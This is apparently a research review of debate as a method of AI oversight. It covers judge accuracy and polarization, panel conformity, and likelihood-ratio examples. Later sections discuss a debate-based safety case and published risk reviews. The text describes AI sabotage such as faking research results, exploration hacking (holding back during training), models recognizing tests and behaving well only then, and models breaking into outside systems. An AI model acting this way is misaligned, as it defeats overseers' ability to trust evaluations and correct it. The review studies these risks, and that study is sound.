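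Human judges were most accurate when their votes were combined. The researchers later sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The figures after debate are close to what the jury theorem predicts, since around 59% of individuals in these experiments were right after a debate, and a majority of three such people would be right about 63% of the time if they erred independently. When most members of a group held the false general belief, the majority was right 19.4% of the time before the debate and 41.7% after it, which is still below chance.

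Discussion among the judges did not measurably improve their accuracy. In one experiment, 127 people talked in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. The debate had raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, and after the discussion it was 62.2%, but their average confidence rose by another five points. Another 105 people each deliberated with two AI judges, and their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Navajas and colleagues found that short discussions made people's estimates on general knowledge questions much more accurate. The results may differ because participants in that study brought separate pieces of knowledge to the group, whereas these judges had mostly learned about the topic from the same debate.

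### AI judges told what to believe

AI models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so Carro and colleagues had to give them mistaken views. They wrote a general belief into each model's instructions and told it to respond "authentically from this perspective". Half of the judges received the true belief and half the false one, so average accuracy before the debate was close to 50%.

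In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each copy read the debate and gave a verdict before hearing from the others. The same debates moved judges further toward whichever view they had started with, as can happen in formal models of belief polarization. Accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among copies that started with the true belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% among those that started with the false belief. Average accuracy hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at the average would miss this effect.

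When models judged alone, their responses to debate varied.

| Judge | Given the true belief, before → after | Given the false belief, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

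GPT-5.2 polarized even more than the Claude panels. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its mistakes, but no model with a false belief was right more than 27% of the time after a debate. People with a false general belief were right 44.4% of the time, though they had also been right more often than most of the models before the debate.

The wording of the instructions may have caused some of the polarization. Before the debate, the researchers only asked the model which statement was correct. Afterward, they also told it to take its prior belief into account and not to rely on general knowledge. This could have stopped a model from using general knowledge to give the right answer despite a false assigned belief. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because consultancy used similar ones and had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its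 assigned belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false. A lone consultant often argued only against the judge's assigned belief, whereas a debate always included arguments for it that the judge could adopt.

Three small open models were much more accurate when the argument for the correct statement came first. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time in that order and 42% in the reverse order. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order. Before using a small model as a judge, a developer should at least present every debate in both orders.

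### Conformity and forced consensus

When the three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the debate, the polarization partly reversed. Accuracy fell from 97.1% to 84.7% for copies with the true belief and rose from 3.9% to 15.3% for copies with the false belief. This was mostly conformity, as judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Minority judges who were right reported more confidence than those who were wrong but changed their answers somewhat more often, though the difference in how often they changed could be due to chance.

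In another version, the panel had to agree on one answer. Minority judges gave in 53.8% of the time, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Nearly all of the drop came from panels where most judges had the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Panels where most judges had the false belief were already wrong so often that their accuracy could not fall much further.

Part of this damage may come from the scoring. The researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, as about 4% did. If all of those panels had begun with a correct majority, they would account for about two thirds of the panels that went from right to wrong. A panel that fails to agree is less harmful than one that confidently endorses a false statement, because a developer can refer the case to someone else.

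Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a mathematical explanation of why pressure to agree is harmful. Suppose that nearly everyone in a group of AI agents is wrong and a few are right. In their model, the correct minority grows from round to round only if

**c < γ ÷ (γ + a)**

Here *c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway. The internalization rate, *a*, is how often an agent that does this also adopts that answer privately. The net correction rate, *γ*, is how much more often agents that see dissent move toward the right answer than away from it.

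If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the limit is 0.6 ÷ 1.1, so the correct minority grows at first only if agents hide less than about 55% of their disagreements. It initially grows by 27% per round if they hide 30%, and shrinks by 28% if they hide 80%, even though agents who reconsider still tend to move toward the truth. In experiments with nine language models, Mansuri and colleagues found that instructions to value cohesion made agents hide more dissent, and that discussion then helped less. The formula assumes that each agent sees at least three others, so it doesn't strictly apply to a panel of three, but a demand for consensus probably has a similar effect there.

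### When a mixed panel helped

Discussion did improve accuracy in some panels. When Carro and colleagues drew seven judges from five models, each with a different demographic profile, accuracy rose from 58.3% after the debate to 64.3% after the discussion. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, minority judges with the false belief changed their answers more often (27.8%) than minority judges with the true belief (11.1%), so discussion favored the truth. Mixed panels of three gained 3.6 percentage points, but that gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

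The mixed panels' advantage may not come from their diversity. They included models that the single-model panels did not, and they were more accurate even before the debate (61.3%, compared with 50.5%). Some of their judges had evidently ignored the false belief and answered from what they knew, so there were more correct answers to spread during the discussion. A fairer test would compare each mixed panel with single-model panels built from each of its members.

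Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. Adding good judges can also help little if they make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct, the best panel of three scored 89.61% and the best single judge scored 89.55%. Panels whose judges discussed the answers never did better than their strongest member working alone.

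A mixed panel can also introduce new biases. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a wrong answer endorsed by seven other participants. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels, 16.7% when they were labelled as members of the model's own group and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another. The groups could be AI systems and humans, different model families, or just "blue" and "green". When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, adding one outsider who gave the right answer raised conformity to 21.4%. Hiding which model wrote which argument may therefore be wise.

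Soffer and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step halved their conformity to an unlabeled majority, but Mansuri and colleagues found that reasoning made agents more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately. The first experiment presented a single set of answers, while the second ran over several rounds. Developers can't assume that a reasoning model will judge independently of the majority.

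### Assigned beliefs and held beliefs

An AI judge given a belief in its instructions may only act as if it holds that belief, unlike a person who has been mistaken for years. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models accept false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Models with the claim in their instructions used it in related tasks. But they often dropped it when another model argued against it over several turns, and their internal activity still differed between the claim and facts they had learned in training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found that when an ordinary model went along with a false fact supplied this way, it almost always named the instructions as the source.

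Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have faced conflicting instructions to speak from the assigned belief and to revise it for good reasons. The polarization of Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore better evidence about how a model follows instructions than about how debate affects a judge who really holds a mistaken belief.

Describing a real person to a model doesn't make it judge as that person would. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 opinions of their human judges. After debates, these AI judges were right up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the humans. They agreed with the human verdicts 66% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o did without a description (68%).

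Training can give a model a more convincing belief. Slocum and colleagues trained models on thousands of invented documents that treated a false claim as true, and most of the beliefs survived hostile questioning. This method normally requires a separate training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model to accept whatever fact appears in a marked part of its instructions, though it abandoned those beliefs more easily when challenged. Debates before judges trained in these ways would be a much better test of whether AI judges polarize.

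The people in both studies had real beliefs, but many beliefs in the second study were probably little more than guesses. Average confidence before the debate was 58%, and the researchers had deliberately chosen topics on which opinions are weak. Most participants could also learn something new from a debate, such as that Concorde carried paying passengers, whereas the AI forecasters had already heard the other side's main arguments. Neither study tested judges who firmly held a wrong belief and knew the opposing case well.

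The groups were also small once divided by belief. Only 45 people with a false general belief took part in the main debate condition of the second study, and their improvement was not significant on its own after correction for multiple tests. Every claim had a known answer, so one debater could usually point to facts that settled it. Researchers could test debate on questions without known answers by using forecasting questions that resolve within a few months. They would record each judge's probability before and after a debate, then score both probabilities once the outcome is known.

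## Whether oversight by debate fails where the forecasters failed

Those debates were about claims in medicine and technology. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reviews earlier work on debate and describes no experiment in which AI systems argued about AI risk before a judge. At the Munk Debate, an audience heard arguments about AI risk, but the debaters were people. We can therefore only infer whether debate would fail on AI risk, and the inference depends on how similar the two settings are.

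| | Forecasters estimating AI risk by 2100 | Judges of AI debates |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to be persuaded? | Opponents who have already taken a position | A judge, who may have no position |
| What counts as success? | Estimates that move closer together | A correct choice between answers |
| Can anyone check the steps? | Very few of them | Most steps in code or mathematics, fewer in science |
| When do outcomes correct mistakes? | Decades later, if ever | Within days for many bugs, perhaps never for other questions |
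| Where do people start? | Medians of 0.1% and 25% in the eight-week study | Mostly between 45% and 55% in debates about unread stories |
| What earns a reward? | In the tournament, predicting others' forecasts and persuading them | For the debaters, winning |

Forecasters and debaters both gained by attacking the other side's case, so their rewards differ less than they seem to. The listeners differ more. In the forecasting studies, the listeners were also arguing and had reputations to protect. A volunteer judge in an experiment has no such reason to resist an argument, but a judge at an AI company might, since a verdict that delays a launch costs the company money.

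### What a judge can learn from people who never agree

A judge doesn't need the debaters to agree. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the estimates of the people arguing, so their study can't show whether an outsider who listened for all eight weeks would have ended with a better estimate.

A developer also needs less from each verdict than a policymaker needs from a forecast. Training uses many verdicts, and Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect judges' random errors to cancel out, whereas extinction by 2100 is a single question with a single outcome.

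Debaters can also show a judge which parts of an answer to check. Much of the work that AI systems do, such as programming, consists of steps that people can check with that guidance. Debate is most useful for answers that a judge can check only with help. Developers don't need it when a program can check the whole answer, and it won't help much when nobody can check any of it.

### Judges have priors too

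Debate may fail too, because a judge is also a person with priors, or an AI model that imitates one. In the COVID-19 debates, strongly confident judges corrected only a third of their wrong answers, and debate did better than consultancy because judges abandoned fewer right ones. Nobody knows which judges start out right about AI risk, so nobody can tell whether keeping their answers would help.

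If most judges share a prior, training won't average it out, and debaters will learn to give the answers it favors, reassuring or alarming, whether or not they are true.

Each case can be right about some questions, depending on how strong the evidence in a debate is compared with how far apart the judges' views are.

### Two judges and a 5% limit

Suppose Lena and Omar must judge whether a new AI model is dangerous, and the company won't deploy it if the probability that it is dangerous is above 5%. Lena starts at 0.12% and Omar at 20%, the final medians of the skeptics and the concerned group in the eight-week study. (Those were estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100, so using them for a single model is only an illustration.) Both judges assign the same likelihood ratio to any evidence they see.

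| What they see | Likelihood ratio | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.12% | 20% |
| A good debate | 10 | 1.2% | 71% |
| A demonstration they can check | 10,000 | 92% | 99.96% |

The debate was good evidence, but it changed neither judge's decision. Lena would still deploy the model and Omar still wouldn't. The likelihood ratio that brings a judge exactly to the limit is

**odds at the limit ÷ judge's prior odds**

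A 5% probability means odds of 1 to 19, so Lena needs a ratio of about 44 to reach it. Omar needs reassuring evidence, with a ratio of about 0.21. Any debate with a ratio between 0.21 and 44 leaves them on opposite sides of the limit. Changing the limit would move this range, but its upper end would still be 208 times its lower end, because that is the ratio of Omar's prior odds to Lena's. For two judges who start at 45% and 55%, as in the debates about unread stories, the upper end is only 1.5 times the lower end, and few debates would leave them divided.

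A debate can even make people who gave the same verdict disagree. If the company asked only whether the model was more likely dangerous than safe, Lena and Omar would both answer no before the debate, but Omar would answer yes after it.

The demonstration with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 settles the matter, but evidence that strong is hard to get. Even if every dangerous model would produce the result, no more than one safe model in 10,000 could do so for the ratio to be that high. Testing 100 safe models without a false alarm isn't enough, because the false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. At that rate the likelihood ratio would be about 33, and Lena's estimate would end just under 4%. The judges would have to see for themselves why a safe model couldn't have produced the result.

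A dramatic event may not meet this standard. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked this back. People who accept that explanation will give the break-ins a much lower likelihood ratio than people who reject it.

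### A bug in code

Suppose instead that the question is whether a program has a serious bug, and that Lena and Omar again start from 0.12% and 20%. If a critic names an input that makes the program fail, both can run the program on that input. A correct program wouldn't fail, so the likelihood ratio is so large that their priors hardly matter.

Debate seems to have worked this way in the code and logic tests described in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions than with consultancy, and rejected about the same share of the right ones. Approving wrong solutions is the worse mistake in training because it rewards the model for flawed work.

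Showing that a program has no bug is harder. If the critic catches 90% of serious bugs and reports none, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and Omar's estimate that the program has one drops from 20% to 2.4%. If the critic catches only half of them, his estimate drops to 11%, and he still won't approve the program. Developers can measure the critic's success rate by planting bugs or by waiting for users to report the ones it missed, but they would have to keep measuring it. The same paper cites Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four oversight games. They found that debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

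### A disputed scientific claim

Now suppose the claim is that a common drug damages the heart. A clinical trial would come out positive 80% of the time if the damage is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. One positive trial has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises Lena's estimate to 1.9% and Omar's to 80%. They are on opposite sides of the 5% limit, as they were after the debate about the AI model. A second, independent positive trial raises their estimates to about 24% and 98%, so both are above the limit.

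AI debaters can quote and explain these trials, but they can't make the existing evidence stronger. If both trials used the same faulty test for heart damage, the second one adds little, and Lena and Omar may disagree about whether the test was faulty. They can still agree on what a better trial would look like and have its results within a few years.

### A safety case based on debate

Nobody can run repeated trials to see how often a model causes a catastrophe. Developers can instead write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe to use in a particular way. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research at the company that built it and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

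The agent works in a data center with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and does what would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data center. The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
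3. The error rate stays low after deployment, because the developers keep putting the agent's work through debates and retraining it.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 999 runs and took only bad actions in the next would have the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues add a separate check for finished papers, in which developers use a paper only if it passes every one of several debates.

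The argument depends on several assumptions. One is that debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments. Another is that the model didn't hold back during training. A model might avoid a winning strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably. A third assumption is that the people whose judgments train the system don't make large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts to establish, and they suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

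Finally, the stakes must be low enough that a few bad actions can't do great harm. Buhl and colleagues think this probably won't be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. They conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

In their scheme, debate judges rule on narrow questions, such as whether a paper contains false claims, and not on whether the agent is dangerous. The developers also exclude questions that involve value judgments. This keeps the debates closer to the bug and the drug trial. But someone still has to read the safety case and decide whether to believe its assumptions. A reader with Lena's prior will accept much weaker evidence that the agent didn't hold back than a reader with Omar's.

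*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes this kind of safety case for departing from established practice. In other safety-critical industries, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. A developer who writes one argues without an opponent, as a consultant does, but an outside reviewer can supply the missing criticism.

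### The same verdict for different reasons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its assessment of misalignment into eight claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely. Others concern how likely safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe. The overall rating was "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

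METR's reviewers reached the same verdict in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

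Invented numbers show why the reasons matter. Each probability below assumes that the conditions above it are true.

| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is able to cause a catastrophe | 50% | 1% |
| It is dangerously misaligned | 2% | 20% |
| Safeguards fail | 10% | 50% |
| All three | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All three, for a later model that is certainly able | 0.2% | 10% |

The company and the reviewer agree completely about the risk from the current model. If the next model is more capable and nothing else changes, their risk estimates will differ by a factor of 50, with one above a 5% limit and the other below it. A debate about the current model that ended with a verdict of "low risk" would hide this disagreement until the more capable model arrived.

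Experience with a model can help reviewers judge its risk, but slowly. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are better evidence that the model isn't reckless than that it isn't waiting for a better opportunity.

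METR had much more access to private data for its November assessments. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but said that the models from July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Publishing that evidence would let others check METR's reasoning, but they might interpret it differently.

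### What the remedies require

Someone has to decide what counts as a neutral jury. Jurors with no opinion might start at 50%, but those odds are about 830 times Lena's starting odds and four times Omar's. The debate that multiplies the odds by 10 would take them to 91%. Majority votes helped on unfamiliar technological topics, but here whoever picks a mixed jury can decide the verdict. If five of nine jurors think like Lena and the rest like Omar, the median after the debate is 1.2%. Replacing one of the five with a juror who thinks like Omar raises it to 71%.

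Acting only on confident verdicts works only if more confident verdicts are more often correct, which was true to some extent in the experiments with known answers. In the two-judge example, though, a company that ignored every verdict below 85% confidence would keep Lena's, because she is almost 99% sure that the model is safe, and discard Omar's. The rule would favor the judge with the stronger prior. Recording how far the debate moved each judge, in log-odds, would be more informative. That movement is the same for Lena and Omar, and it measures the strength of the debate separately from the judges' prior beliefs.

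To turn a broad claim into near-term tests, people must agree in advance on what each result would mean. The forecasters' best question would have closed only about 5% of the gap between them, but a developer can test a model this week instead of waiting until 2030. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that companies don't make structured claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control.

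Models may also notice that they are being tested, which was part of METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in March. Suppose a dangerous model recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves well only in those, while a safe model always behaves well. Passing a test then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and lowers Omar's estimate only from 20% to 18%.

Reporting a range is easy for the judges, but someone else then has to make the decision. "Between 1% and 71%" accurately summarizes what Lena and Omar think after the debate, but the company must still either deploy the model or not. If one judge's estimate above 5% is enough to stop deployment, the most worried judge decides the outcome, and if every judge's estimate must be above 5%, the least worried judge does. Training has the same problem, because the range must be converted into a single reward before a model can learn from it.

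The last remedy is to state the strength of the evidence separately from the probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, since one of the three visible sides has one. Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides are known to be blank, so up to four could have a star, which makes the Plausibility of a star 4/6, and the gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance.

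The same method can show that Lena and Omar disagree less than their probabilities suggest, or that they really disagree. Suppose each assigns 99% to ignorance and divides the remaining 1% in proportion to their original probability.

| | Evidence of danger (Belief) | Evidence of safety | Ignorance | Plausibility of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.0012% | 0.9988% | 99% | 99.0% |
| Omar | 0.2% | 0.8% | 99% | 99.2% |

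Their probabilities differ by a factor of 167, but both think they know almost nothing. If they claimed no ignorance, Lena would be 99.88% certain that the model is safe and Omar would be 80% certain, which is a real disagreement about the evidence. Lohn recommends that policymakers distinguish between these situations by asking experts how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against it.

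This requires judges who can separate what they know from what they guess. The company also still has to decide how much ignorance it will accept before it deploys the model, because with 99% ignorance, Belief is far below the 5% limit and Plausibility is far above it.
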